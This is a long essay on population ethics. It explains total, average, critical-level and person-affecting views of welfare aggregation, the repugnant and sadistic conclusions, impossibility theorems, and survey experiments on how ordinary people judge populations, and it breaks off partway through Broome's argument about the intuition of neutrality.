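# Human Moral Judgements about the Future and the Impartial Aggregation of Welfare across Generations and Species

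## What it means to add up welfare impartially

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many individuals will ever live, who they will be and how well their lives will go. One long-standing approach is impartial aggregation, which ranks possible futures by adding up the welfare in them and counts a unit of welfare the same whoever has it, whenever they live and whatever their species. Utilitarians have defended versions of this approach since Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century. It bears on practical questions such as how much effort to spend on preventing human extinction, how to treat farmed animals, and whether a future full of artificial minds could be a good one. Recently, psychologists have begun to test whether people with no training in philosophy judge futures in even roughly this way.

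Welfare (many philosophers say "well-being") is how well a life or an experience goes for the one who has it. Not all goodness is welfare. The serenity of a Vermeer painting, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, is a kind of goodness but isn't good for the painting. Welfare can also be negative, as when a person in terrible and permanent agony has a life that is worse for them than no life at all. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists in. Hedonists say it is the balance of pleasure over pain, others say it is the satisfaction of desires, and others list several goods, such as friendship and knowledge. Adding up welfare requires a common scale, but not an answer to this dispute.

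An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better or worse. Three small worlds show how axiologies can rank outcomes differently. World A contains 10 humans, each at welfare 10. World B contains 30 humans, each at welfare 5. World C contains 10 humans, each at welfare 10, and 100 chickens, each at welfare 1.

| World | Total welfare | Average welfare | Total, humans only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 100 |
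| B | 150 | 5 | 150 |
| C | 200 | about 1.8 | 100 |

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more welfare in total. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, writes this total as N × Q, the number of individuals times their average quality of life. The total view ranks the worlds C, B, A, from best to worst. On the average view, only Q matters, and the ranking is reversed to A, B, C. If the total leaves out the chickens, B ranks first, and A and C are tied.

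The total and average views can rank outcomes differently only when the number of individuals differs. If the same individuals exist in every outcome, dividing by their number doesn't change the ranking, so a person can be sure that welfare should be summed for a fixed group without knowing how to rank A and B. Greaves makes this point in *Population axiology* (2017), and adds that the total view, unlike the average view, needs a zero on the scale, usually the level at which a life becomes worth living. Where the zero is set can change the total view's ranking. Suppose that lives become worth living at 3 on the scale above. Subtracting 3 from everyone's welfare makes A worth 70, B worth 60, and C, with its hundred chickens now at −2, worth −130. The total view then ranks the worlds A, B, C, as the average view does.

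On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. Applying this view requires knowing who the people are, which the table omits. Suppose A's ten humans are the same ten who live in C, and are also among the thirty in B. Moving from A to B lowers each of them from 10 to 5 and adds twenty people with lives at 5. Whether B is better for those twenty depends on a further premise, which Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) spell out in *Population ethical intuitions*: an outcome can be better for someone only if that person exists in both of the outcomes compared. On this premise, B is better for nobody, so it cannot be better than A, despite its extra 50 units. C is neither better nor worse than A, because the ten humans fare the same and the chickens do not exist in A. If B's thirty people are all different from A's ten, nobody is better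 or worse off in either world, so neither world can be better.

### Sidgwick and the point of view of the universe

The classic statement of impartiality is in *The Methods of Ethics* by the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1907). He first considers a single life, and argues that a person has no reason to care less about a moment just because it comes later, though they may allow for the future being less certain. A person's overall good is the sum of the goods of these moments. Sidgwick then applies the same reasoning to individuals. Universal good is made up of the goods of all individuals, and no individual's good is more important than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless there are special grounds for expecting more good in one case than in the other.

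A critic can accept the first half of this and object to the second, because someone who endures a bad year for a good decade gets the decade, while the ten people of world A, whose welfare is halved so that twenty others may live, get nothing back. Sidgwick replied that the principle was, on reflection, as self-evident to him as an axiom of mathematics. That reply will persuade only people who also find it self-evident.

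He did follow it where it led. The time at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness, he wrote, so posterity counts as much as the living, apart from the uncertainty. Sidgwick also thought it "arbitrary and unreasonable" to leave out the pleasure of any sentient being. He conceded that comparing human pleasures with those of animals is even more obscure than comparing one human's with another's, and answered that every moralist who refuses to ignore animals has the same difficulty. On numbers he was just as explicit: assuming that life on average is happy, population should grow up to the point where the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is greatest. That is the total view, and by it B's 30 × 5 beats A's 10 × 10. (Push the arithmetic far enough and a vast population with lives barely worth living beats any flourishing one, which Derek Parfit later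 named the repugnant conclusion.)

### Five claims that can come apart

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Consequentialism* breaks classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent, so a person can accept one and reject the other. The part of the doctrine that ranks outcomes consists of five claims: only welfare counts; it adds up across individuals; possible people count the same as actual people; welfare counts equally whenever it occurs; and it counts equally whatever the species of the individual.

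Anyone who thinks a world containing only a Vermeer is better than an empty one denies that only welfare counts. Many ordinary people seem to deny it too. *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* (Caviola and Greene, 2024) reports that people value beauty, complexity, biodiversity and wisdom for their own sake as well as for their effects on welfare. Someone who values biodiversity in this way might prefer C to A because C has two species, regardless of the chickens' welfare.

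Other critics object that simple addition ignores how welfare is distributed. If welfare in world A were redistributed so that five people were at 18 and five at 2, the total would still be 100 and the average still 10, so the new world would be no worse on either view. An egalitarian, who thinks inequality is bad in itself, would call it worse. So would a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Some philosophers object to adding more generally, and hold that small differences for many people can never outweigh a big difference for a few. Caviola and Greene call it an open question whether that view is common outside philosophy.

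The twenty extra people in B will never exist if A comes about, and some views may leave them out of the sum for that reason. Greaves sorts these views by whom they count. Presentists count only people alive now, actualists count everyone who actually lives at some time, and necessitarians count only those who will exist whichever option is chosen. In a choice between A and B, a necessitarian counts only the ten people who exist in both, and gets 100 for A and 50 for B. Doubts about counting merely possible people are compatible with full concern for other species. Peter Singer, best known for arguing that an animal's species is no reason to discount its interests, has discussed the necessitarian position with some sympathy under the name "the prior existence view".

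Suppose A's ten people all live now, while B's thirty live in three generations of ten, a century apart. Someone with a pure time preference counts welfare for less merely because it comes later. If they halve its weight with each century, B is worth 50 + 25 + 12.5, or 87.5, and falls below A. Sidgwick allowed discounting for a different reason, which is that later generations might never exist.

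Species-neutrality is the claim that the same amount of welfare counts equally whichever species has it. It is often misheard as the claim that a chicken is worth as much as a person. In world C, each chicken has a welfare of 1, a tenth of each human's, and so adds a tenth as much to the total. Species-neutrality only rules out discounting that 1 again because it belongs to a chicken. If chicken welfare is given a weight of w, C is worth 100 + 100w, which makes it better than A if w is above zero and better than B only if w is above a half. But a person could also rank C below B while weighting chickens and humans equally, if they think a chicken's life goes less well than stated. At 0.4 per chicken, for example, C's total is 140. That person disagrees about how well chickens' lives go, not about a moral principle, and we can't tell which kind of disagreement it is from their ranking alone.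 The same ambiguity will arise for minds that run on computers, to which substrate-neutrality extends the rule.

### Better outcomes and right acts

None of the five claims is about what anyone ought to do. Sidgwick saw that he needed a separate premise for that, and added that as a rational being he was bound to aim at good generally, "not merely at a particular part of it". Someone can accept his ranking of outcomes but reject this premise, and most moral theories allow for that. Greaves points out that philosophers who think some acts are wrong whatever their results still need an axiology, because they too must give some weight to the good an act does (a few have dissented). They then limit how far the axiology determines what people ought to do. Side-constraints forbid certain means to a good end, and prerogatives permit people to give their own lives and projects more weight than an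 impartial sum would.

The example illustrates both. Suppose an official could turn A into B by seizing half of what makes the ten people's lives go well and using it to support twenty newcomers. Someone can consistently judge B the better world, because its total welfare is 150 rather than 100, and still hold that nobody may take these things from the ten without their consent. Or suppose the change requires each couple in A to raise four more children. Someone can consistently think that the result would be better and that the couples are free to refuse.

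A utilitarian can have impartial reasons to favour some people over others. Sidgwick thought that, for the sake of universal good, each person ought chiefly to look after a limited number of others, mostly those closely connected with them. A parent who puts her own children first may therefore be following an impartial theory.

This distinction complicates the experiments, because refusing to bring about an outcome is poor evidence of thinking it worse. The best-known case is the runaway trolley about to kill five people. Most people approve of diverting it onto a track where it will kill one person, but disapprove of pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop it. In one study that Caviola and Greene describe, 59 per cent approved of using a switch to drop the man through a trapdoor, and 31 per cent approved of pushing him by hand. The death toll is the same in both versions, so the difference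 of 28 percentage points reflects a judgement about acts, unless people count the push itself as part of the outcome. Caviola and colleagues therefore ask participants which population is better, or which they would prefer to come into existence, not what anyone would be willing to do about it.

### Four meanings of "consistent"

Whether ordinary judgements are consistent with impartial aggregation depends on the meaning of "consistent", which writers on the subject use in at least four senses.

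The least demanding standard is that people pick the outcome the theory ranks higher. Meeting it is weak evidence for any one theory, because rival theories often favour the same outcome. The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom gave participants a happiness scale from 1, very sad, to 5, very happy, and the vast majority preferred one person at level 5 to fifteen people at level 1. The average view favours this choice, but the total view may favour it too, because Caviola and colleagues point out that participants may well have read "very sad" as negative welfare. If level 5 is a welfare of +2 and level 1 is a welfare of −2, the totals are 2 and −30, so the total view also ranks the one happy person higher. Only a choice on which the theories disagree, like the one between A and B, can show which theory people's judgements match.

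A stricter meaning of consistency is that people reach the verdict by the same principle. Sidgwick cites Adam Smith as someone who accepted only the looser kind. Smith agreed that the qualities people approve of are always useful or agreeable, but denied that their usefulness is the main source of the approval. Changing the case can show which principle is at work. If the hundred chickens in C were miserable, at −1 each, C's total would fall from 200 to zero. Someone who had preferred C to A for its welfare should then prefer A, but someone who had preferred C for its biodiversity would have no such reason to switch.

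"Consistent" can also mean that a person's judgements do not contradict one another, whether or not they fit any theory. Contradictions can easily arise when comparing three worlds: A has ten people with splendid lives, B has thirty people with middling lives, and C is A with a hundred contented chickens added. C seems better than A, because adding the chickens harms nobody and seems a small improvement. A seems better than B, because its people have much better lives. B seems better than C, because twenty extra human lives seem worth more than a hundred chickens. Each judgement is reasonable on its own, but no ranking of the three worlds is compatible with all of them.

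However, not every departure from the total view is a contradiction of this kind. In a survey by the economist Dean Spears, summarised by Caviola and colleagues, 69 per cent of participants thought a smaller population with bad lives was better than a larger one, but only 46 per cent thought a larger population with excellent lives was better than a smaller one. At least 23 per cent therefore agreed with the total view about bad lives but not about excellent ones. They may have been confused, or they may equally have held the coherent view that adding misery is bad and adding happiness is neutral, which philosophers call the asymmetry. Some of their comments also showed worries about overpopulation, which would make the answers harder to interpret.

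Lastly, people may disagree with a theory at first but accept it after reflection. Sidgwick sought this kind of agreement when he appealed to what his readers could justify to themselves when they "sit down in a cool hour", a phrase he took from Bishop Butler. Caviola and Greene draw a comparison with a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. People who do well on such puzzles also give more utilitarian answers to trolley problems, and Caviola and colleagues found that prompting participants to reflect strengthened their preference for the population with the better total. Caviola and Greene say that the link with puzzle-solving does not make utilitarianism the better theory. Anyone can check the answer to the puzzle by adding up the prices, but nobody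 has a way to check whether B is better than A without already assuming some view about how welfare adds up.

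## Totals, averages and the weight of suffering

Adding up welfare lets people ignore everyone a choice doesn't affect, which is its great attraction. The average view doesn't allow this. A couple deciding whether to have a child would need to know how happy the ancient Romans were, because a child with a welfare of 50 raises the average for all of history if everyone else averages 40, and lowers it if everyone else averages 60. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) call a theory "separable" if the unaffected make no difference. All additive theories are separable, because they give each life a value that depends only on how well that life goes, and then sum these values. The total view is the simplest additive theory, but a prioritarian theory can be additive too.

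Adding also means that enough small goods outweigh any large one, and many philosophers find the consequences hard to accept.

### The repugnant conclusion

Ten billion people at welfare 100, on a scale where lives above 0 are worth living, have a total welfare of one trillion. Two trillion people at welfare 1 have a total of two trillion, so on the total view theirs is the better world, although their lives are barely worth living. However happy the ten billion are, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would have a higher total. This is the repugnant conclusion, which Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

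Parfit also showed how to reach that conclusion in steps. *Was lockdown life worth living?* recounts one of his cases, in which a population doubles while its average welfare falls by about a third. Housing might be worse and schools more crowded, but everyone's life is still good, and total welfare is a third higher. Someone who calls that an improvement then faces the same question about the next doubling. After twelve doublings, ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have become about 41 trillion people with a welfare of about 0.8 each, and total welfare is nearly 32 times the original.

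A person can refuse the very first doubling, on the ground that numbers never make up for lost quality. The philosopher Michael Huemer has an argument that doesn't rely on it. Suppose each of the ten billion people gains one unit of welfare, and a trillion new people come into existence at welfare 1. Everyone who was there before is better off and the newcomers have lives worth living, so this looks like a change for the better. Now suppose everyone moves to 3. The 1.01 trillion people are equal, and their total has risen from 2.01 to 3.03 trillion, so this looks like a change for the better too. If it is, a world where nobody is above 3 is better than the original one. (The numbers here are only an illustration.)

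The move to equality is the easier one to attack. Each of the original people loses 98 units and each newcomer gains 2, so anyone who thinks that small gains for many can't outweigh large losses for a few will reject it. Huemer accepts the conclusion. In *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008), he argues that opposition to it rests on a bare intuition, that several distorting factors may influence this intuition, and that the theories devised to avoid the conclusion have even stranger results.

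On the total view, the vast population can be better even if some of its members are miserable. Three trillion people at welfare 1 and ten billion at −100 would together have twice the total welfare of the ten billion people at 100. Philosophers call this the very repugnant conclusion. It seems to me and to many others harder to accept, because tiny pleasures have to make up for agony as well as for lost quality of life.

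*Population ethics and conflict-of-value imprecision* argues that the conclusion is a problem for any moral theory on which welfare matters when everything else is equal, not just for utilitarianism, and that it is hard to think of a decent theory on which welfare doesn't matter in this way.

### Averages and compromises

The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion because it ranks a population with an average welfare of 100 above one with an average of 1, however large each population is. But suppose ten people live at −100 and an eleventh joins them at −90. Total welfare falls from −1,000 to −1,090, while average welfare rises from −100 to about −99.1. The average view therefore counts the change as an improvement, even though it adds a person in torment and makes nobody better off.

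A related problem arises in happy worlds. If 100 people have welfare 50, adding one person at −10 lowers the average to 49.4, while adding 100 people at 10 lowers it to 30. The average view therefore implies that adding one person whose life is worse than nothing is better than adding 100 people whose lives are worth living. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion.

Greaves surveys several attempts at a compromise, including critical-level theories, which subtract a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding it up. If the amount is 5, a life at 1 counts as −4, and no number of such lives can beat the ten billion people at 100. But lives at 6 count as 1 each, so enough of them still can. These theories also have a sadistic conclusion, because adding 100 people at 4 counts as −100, which is worse than the −55 from adding one person at −50. Raising the critical level makes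 the repugnant result milder and the sadistic one worse.

Variable value theories multiply average welfare by a number that grows with the population, but more and more slowly, towards a ceiling. If the ceiling is 20 billion, a world where every life has a welfare of 1 can never be worth more than 20 billion. For large populations, however, these theories behave much like the average view and share its sadistic conclusion.

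The philosopher Theodore Sider found a formula that escapes both conclusions, though he didn't put it forward as true. It lists the happy people from best off to worst off and gives each a smaller weight than the one before. Suppose Jim's welfare is 100, Bob's is 20, and the formula divides the welfare of whoever is second by 1.1. The pair then scores about 118. If both were at 61 instead, they would be equal and their total welfare would be higher, but they would score only about 116. The formula therefore ranks the unequal pair higher, though hardly anyone thinks inequality is worth a loss of welfare.

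### What the impossibility theorems prove

Parfit hoped someone would find a theory without such flaws, which he called Theory X. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius and others have since proved that, for several lists of modest-looking requirements, no ranking of populations can meet every requirement on the list. A typical list rules out the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion and Sider's kind of preference for inequality, among other things.

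*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) describes the method as finding a cycle of worlds, each better than the next according to one of the requirements. Huemer's argument gives a simple example. The world with a trillion newcomers is better than the original, and the equal world at 3 is better still. Anyone who rejects the repugnant conclusion must also hold that the original is better than the equal world at 3, which completes the cycle.

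Denying that adding worthwhile lives is an improvement, or even that it is harmless, could break this particular circle. Greaves points out that this doesn't solve the problem, because some of Arrhenius's theorems replace that assumption with a ban on the sadistic conclusion. Giving up ranking outcomes and talking only about what people ought to do doesn't help either, since Arrhenius has proved parallel results about obligations.

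According to *Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics*, the theorems appear to show that at least one of our considered moral beliefs is false, which may seem to imply that no moral theory can be justified. The proofs establish only that at least one item on each list must be rejected, and they leave open which one.

The requirement to avoid the repugnant conclusion stands out as a candidate for rejection. As Arrhenius observes in *One more axiological impossibility theorem*, the earlier theorems all include a requirement that rules out this conclusion. The total view meets all their other requirements, so a person who accepts the repugnant conclusion and closely related ones can avoid the contradiction in every theorem. Other philosophers would rather deny that welfare has the structure of ordinary numbers, or allow that some populations are neither better nor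 worse than each other nor equally good. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) continues the search for a formula, but any formula that avoids both conclusions must break some other requirement in each theorem that rules out both.

In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers, economists and demographers jointly stated that an approach to population ethics can be minimally adequate without avoiding the repugnant conclusion, and that avoiding it should no longer be the field's central goal. Some took this position because they believe the conclusion, some because they are unsure but wouldn't much mind if it were true, and others because they think it makes no sense.

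Commenters on *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary* (2021), an online post announcing the statement, complained that it offered little new argument and relied on the authority of its signatories. One asked how anybody could know that 30 equally prominent people didn't disagree. Dean Spears, one of the signatories, replied that it took a substantive position and that such collaborations are common in other fields. The critics are right that 29 signatures aren't a survey, but the statement does show that some experts who know the alternatives well don't treat the repugnant conclusion as disqualifying.

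### How many happy lives make up for a miserable one

On the total view, happiness makes up for an equal amount of suffering. Caviola and colleagues tested whether ordinary people agree in the first three of their nine online experiments with Americans. In Study 1a, which had 474 participants, one group imagined a world of 1,000 people, in which the happy ones had experiences "similar to the feeling of falling in love" and the unhappy ones had experiences "similar to the feeling of being tortured". They gave the percentage of happy people at which it would be better for this world to exist than not. The average answer was 75.6 per cent. Another group answered the same question about the share of happy time in each person's life, and their average was 75.0 per cent.

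At 75 per cent, the world contains 750 happy people and 250 unhappy ones. If that world is only just worth having, the good in the 750 lives equals the bad in the 250, so each unhappy life counts for three times as much as each happy one. In general, a threshold of p per cent implies that an unhappy life counts for p / (100 − p) times as much as a happy one.

This result doesn't establish that people think suffering matters three times as much as happiness, because torture may be further below neutral than falling in love is above it. A participant who gave equal amounts of happiness and suffering equal weight would also have answered 75 per cent if they thought torture was three times as intense as falling in love.

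Study 1b was designed to put suffering and happiness on one scale, from −100 for the worst suffering imaginable to +100 for the best bliss imaginable, with very mild feelings at −1 and +1. Each of its 356 participants considered one of four worlds. The last column of the table shows the answer simple addition would give if "mild" meant 1 and "extreme" meant 100.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Happy share required, on average | Implied weight of an unhappy life | Happy share at which the total is zero |
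|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72.0% | 2.6 | 50% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82.0% | 4.5 | 99% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 61.9% | 1.6 | 1% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 64.6% | 1.8 | 50% |

Participants required more happy people when the suffering was extreme, but the differences are tiny compared with those in the last column. In a world where 82 per cent are at +1 and 18 per cent are at −100, average welfare is about −17. People who find that world acceptable can't be giving suffering extra weight, at least if they took the scale literally. Perhaps they imagined mild happiness as much better than +1, or were mostly comparing the number of happy and unhappy people. Either way, the three-to-one figure from Study 1a is not a fixed rate at which people trade happiness against suffering.

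Study 1c dealt with intensity more directly. The 278 participants read that the happy and unhappy experiences were mild and equally intense, so that anyone would find an hour of each neutral overall. The researchers excluded the four people who didn't accept this. The average threshold was still 61.8 per cent for populations and 60.4 per cent for individual lives, which implies a weight of about 1.5 or 1.6.

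The most common answer, however, was 51 per cent. About 37 per cent of participants answered 50 or 51, compared with about 20 per cent for mild happiness and mild suffering in Study 1b. So a large minority weighs happiness and suffering equally once it is clear that they are equally intense, and the average is higher because others want much more happiness than suffering. Those others can accept, without contradiction, that people in this world would find the mixture neutral and still judge that the world as a whole isn't worth having.

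People seem to demand even more happiness to offset suffering when they have to act themselves. In the researchers' preliminary studies, participants gave higher answers when asked what share of people would have to be happy before they would push a button to create the population. The psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman had earlier asked 14 people whether they would press a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. Nobody would, and all but one said that no number of beneficiaries would be enough. With 14 participants, this is only weak evidence, and it concerns acts rather than outcomes.

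In Studies 1a and 1c, answers about a population closely matched answers about a single life. Sidgwick drew a similar parallel when he went from adding up the moments of a life to adding up people. But the researchers suggest a less flattering explanation for the match. People may find it hard to evaluate a population, so they imagine one life with the same mixture of good and bad instead. A single life has no population size, so people who think this way would consider average welfare and neglect the number of people.

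### More people or happier people

In Study 3a, population size did affect participants' preferences. The 789 participants compared pairs of civilisations that would last for millions of years, one with ten times as many people as the other. Everyone in both had the same welfare, and the instructions ruled out overpopulation and resource shortages. Participants rated which civilisation they would prefer to come into existence on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger).

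| Inhabitants | 1,000 or 10,000 | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

Someone who cared only about averages would answer 4 every time. Participants instead wanted fewer unhappy people at every size, and more happy people up to a point. At a billion, they slightly preferred the smaller happy civilisation. Part of this apparent departure from the total view seems to come from a dislike of enormous populations as such, since the scores for neutral people fall in much the same way. Several participants mentioned overcrowding even though they had accepted that there wouldn't be any. The median answer for the ideal size was 1.5 million for a happy civilisation and 100 for an unhappy one. The researchers couldn't explain why the answer for an unhappy civilisation wasn't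 zero.

In *Making people happy or making happy people?*, Spears (2017) had found a similar mixture by asking participants to choose between policies and rank populations. On average, increasing the population in an option made participants more likely to choose it. In his ranking task, as summarised by Caviola and Althaus's team, only 35 per cent thought a larger population with good lives was better than a smaller one, and only 12 per cent were indifferent to size when the quality of life was the same. He described the larger population only as "many more" people, so it is hard to say how much larger participants imagined it to be.

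Study 3b held total welfare fixed. About half of its 825 participants chose between happy civilisations, for example 4,000 people at +60 or 6,000 at +40, which both come to 240,000. They strongly preferred the smaller, happier civilisation, with a mean of 2.28 on a scale where 1 favoured it and 4 meant no preference. The other participants chose between unhappy civilisations, and preferred the larger population with milder suffering about as strongly. Only 47 per cent recognised that the two totals were equal, but the results were the same among those who got every question right, so poor arithmetic can't fully explain these preferences.

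Study 3c set average welfare against total welfare. Of its 461 participants, 213 compared 1,000 people at +100 with various larger happy populations, and the other 248 made the equivalent comparisons for unhappy ones. The researchers told about half of all participants to go with their gut reaction and the rest to think long and hard. The table gives the scores for happy populations, where 7 favours the larger population.

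| Alternative to 1,000 people at +100 | Its total, compared with theirs | Gut reaction | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at +90 | 90 times | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at +70 | 70 times | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at +50 | 50 times | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at +50 | 500 times | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at +50 | 500,000 times | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Participants accepted a fall in average welfare from 100 to 90 in exchange for 99,000 extra people, but rejected a fall to 50 even for nearly a billion. The researchers think this suggests that people want the average to stay above some minimum, whatever the total. They also think participants would probably reject the repugnant conclusion, though they never asked anyone about a vast population with welfare of +1. The scale calls for some caution, because 159 of the 622 people recruited failed a question about what 0 meant, most because they thought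 it meant extreme unhappiness. The researchers excluded these people, but found the same pattern when they included them.

In Study 3d, 245 of the 482 participants considered unhappy populations and the rest considered happy ones. The strangest result came from the first group, who compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at −100 with one of 2,000 people, half at −100 and half at −90. On average, they judged the larger civilisation better, even though it contains all the suffering of the smaller one and nearly as much again. Its average, however, is higher, at −95. Participants favoured adding the extra people even more strongly when those people were at −10.

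People probably don't think it is good to create tormented people as long as others are in even greater torment. When the researchers asked the same participants directly about adding unhappy people who are less unhappy than the current average, they tended to call it bad, and in Study 2 people judged that adding a single unhappy person made a world worse. About 35 per cent of those who considered unhappy populations rejected such additions in general but favoured them in the concrete comparisons. Study 3d presented two separate civilisations rather than one that grows, so participants may have judged each as a whole. They may also have asked themselves which they would rather be born into, and the average is the right measure for that question.

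Reflection moved people towards totals in both Study 3c and Study 3d, but not very far. In Study 3d the shift was statistically significant for happy populations but not for unhappy ones, where participants who had reflected still favoured adding people at −90. A short instruction to think harder is also a weak substitute for what philosophers usually mean by reflection, which is working back and forth between principles and judgements about cases until the two agree (reflective equilibrium).

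In *Reflective Equilibrium Behaviour*, Schönegger and Grodeck (2022) studied that process with 600 online participants, who could endorse any number of principles about populations and then judged particular cases. The title of their chapter, *Concrete Over Abstract*, indicates that judgements about cases tended to prevail over principles. If that holds in general, people who notice the conflict in Study 3d may give up the principle that adding miserable people is bad, which most philosophers would keep.

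Two well-known habits of judgement may also contribute. In an experiment by psychologist Daniel Bartels, participants preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900, apparently because 75 per cent sounds better than 26 per cent. Psychologists call this proportion dominance, and Bartels found that it weakens when people reflect, just as the preference for averages does. The other habit is scope insensitivity. In a 1992 study, people were willing to pay about the same amount to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. That study is less similar to Study 3c than it first appears, because each person saw only one number, whereas participants in Study 3c saw both population sizes side by side.

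In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, David Reinstein of The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, called the work by Caviola and his co-authors a strong start that needs follow-up. One of the researchers was more cautious in the comments on *The psychology of population ethics*, noting that most people have never thought about these questions and that their answers often depend on framing. But the finding that very few people follow one rule does seem solid. In Study 3d, at most 16 per cent gave the strictest total-view answer to any of the three comparisons.

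### When most individuals are in the background

Anyone who cares about both totals and averages holds, at least roughly, a non-additive axiology. Tarsney and Thomas prove that in a large enough world, holding such an axiology rather than an additive one often makes very little practical difference.

Suppose that ten billion people live at welfare 1. We could raise them all to 2, or leave them as they are and create a trillion more people at 1.5. On the average view, raising the ten billion is better, because creating people at 1.5 would leave the average below 2. Now suppose that there are also 100 trillion other individuals, all at welfare 0, whom we can't affect. Raising the ten billion brings the average for everyone to about 0.0002. Creating the trillion brings it to about 0.015, which is 75 times as high. The average view now favours creating the trillion people, which the total view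 favours in both cases.

Suppose the background population contains N individuals with an average welfare of z, and an option adds n individuals with an average of x. The new average is z + n(x − z)/(N + n). If N is much larger than n, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the ranking depends on n(x − z). This is the formula of a critical-level theory whose critical level is the background's average. Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for variable value theories, and show that various egalitarian theories converge with prioritarian ones.

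So the average view loses its main advantage. Take a background of ten trillion individuals at welfare 0. Adding ten billion people at 100 raises the average to about 0.1, while adding two trillion at 1 raises it to about 0.17, so the average view ranks adding the barely good lives higher. Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, argue more broadly that many theories reputed to avoid the repugnant conclusion don't avoid it in every case, and that the usual formal definitions hide this by excluding some repugnant cases. The average view also keeps its main drawback, since adding a life at −1 to a background that averages −5 counts as an improvement of 4.

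Whether the real background population is large enough depends partly on how much weight animals get. Tarsney and Thomas point out that at any time in recent history the Earth has held billions of mammals, trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects and other animals, and that there may be life elsewhere. Giving animals little or no weight would make the background much smaller, but they argue against shrinking it in this way.

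Whether the background counts as large also depends on how many lives a choice affects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that a civilisation spread across the stars could support at least 10³² human lives of a century each. Ten quintillion animals a year for a billion years would come to only 10²⁸, so the Earth's past would no longer be a large background compared with such a future, and the average view would go back to ranking outcomes by their averages. Tarsney and Thomas argue more modestly that, in the real world, the background is at least much larger than the present human population, and that this substantially raises the importance of humanity's survival on the average view.

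## Whether creating a happy life makes the world better

Most of the people whose lives depend on humanity's survival do not exist yet, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether their happiness is a reason to bring them into existence. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are in favour of "making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this thought the intuition of neutrality. According to this intuition, a new child's effects on others count, such as delighting her grandparents or using up scarce water, but the goodness of her own life does not make the world better or worse. Broome shares the intuition but explains in the article why he concluded that he had to give it up.

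The intuition is easiest to see in what economists leave out when they value a safer road. They count the lives it will save but not the children and grandchildren the survivors will go on to have, although these descendants together will enjoy far more welfare than the survivors. Broome knew of no economist who had included descendants in such a valuation. He doesn't think overcrowding can explain the omission, because existing people use up resources too, and nobody takes that as a reason to stop saving them.

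Neutrality has limits, since nearly everyone thinks it bad to add a person whose life is full of suffering, and Broome allows that some people may welcome adding a person whose life is extremely good. He calls the range between these extremes the neutral range. The asymmetry has no upper limit, because it treats every miserable life as bad and every happy life as neutral, however happy.

A person-affecting view leads to neutrality if it assumes that a person can be better off in one outcome than in another only when they exist in both. But the same assumption implies that creating a child who will live in agony doesn't make the world worse. Caviola and colleagues say one can get the asymmetry instead by holding that existing can be worse for a person than never existing, but can't be better. This premise looks chosen for its result, though they cite the philosopher Jacob Nebel's work as showing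 that it is more defensible than it first appears.

In *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, Rabinowicz (2009) doubts that it is wrong to compare a life with non-existence. He points out that it makes sense to wish, for a man's own sake, that he had never been born. Anyone who agrees should probably accept that a happy woman can be glad, for her own sake, that she was born. On a person-affecting view, happy lives could then make the world better. Rabinowicz still defends neutrality, arguing that a life can be good for the person who lives it without making the world better.

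### A child at 5 and a child at 8

Suppose a couple can have no child, a child with a lifetime welfare of 5, or the same child with a lifetime welfare of 8. Nobody else gains or loses whatever they do, and both levels lie in the neutral range. The world with the child at 8 is better than the world with her at 5, because it is better for her and the same for everyone else. But if "neutral" means that the world with the child is exactly as good as the world without her, then both of these worlds are as good as the world with no child, and therefore as good as each other.

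This is Broome's argument, with numbers in place of his diagrams. It shows that at most one level of welfare can be neutral in this sense. If that level is 5, creating a child with a welfare level of 8 makes the world better, and creating a child with a level of 4 makes it worse.

The natural repair is to say that the world with the child and the world without her are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between staying in France with his mother, who desperately needed him, and leaving to join the Free French forces. Perhaps neither choice was better. They don't seem to have been exactly equal either, since a slightly more comfortable passage to Britain would not have made leaving the better choice. If having a child is like this, a life at 5 and a life at 8 can each be neither better nor worse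 than no child, even though 8 is better than 5.

Broome considers this repair and finds that it makes neutrality "greedy". Suppose Anna and Ben already exist, and compare three worlds:

| World | Anna | Ben | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 10 | does not exist |
| Q | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| R | 10 | 9 | 8 |

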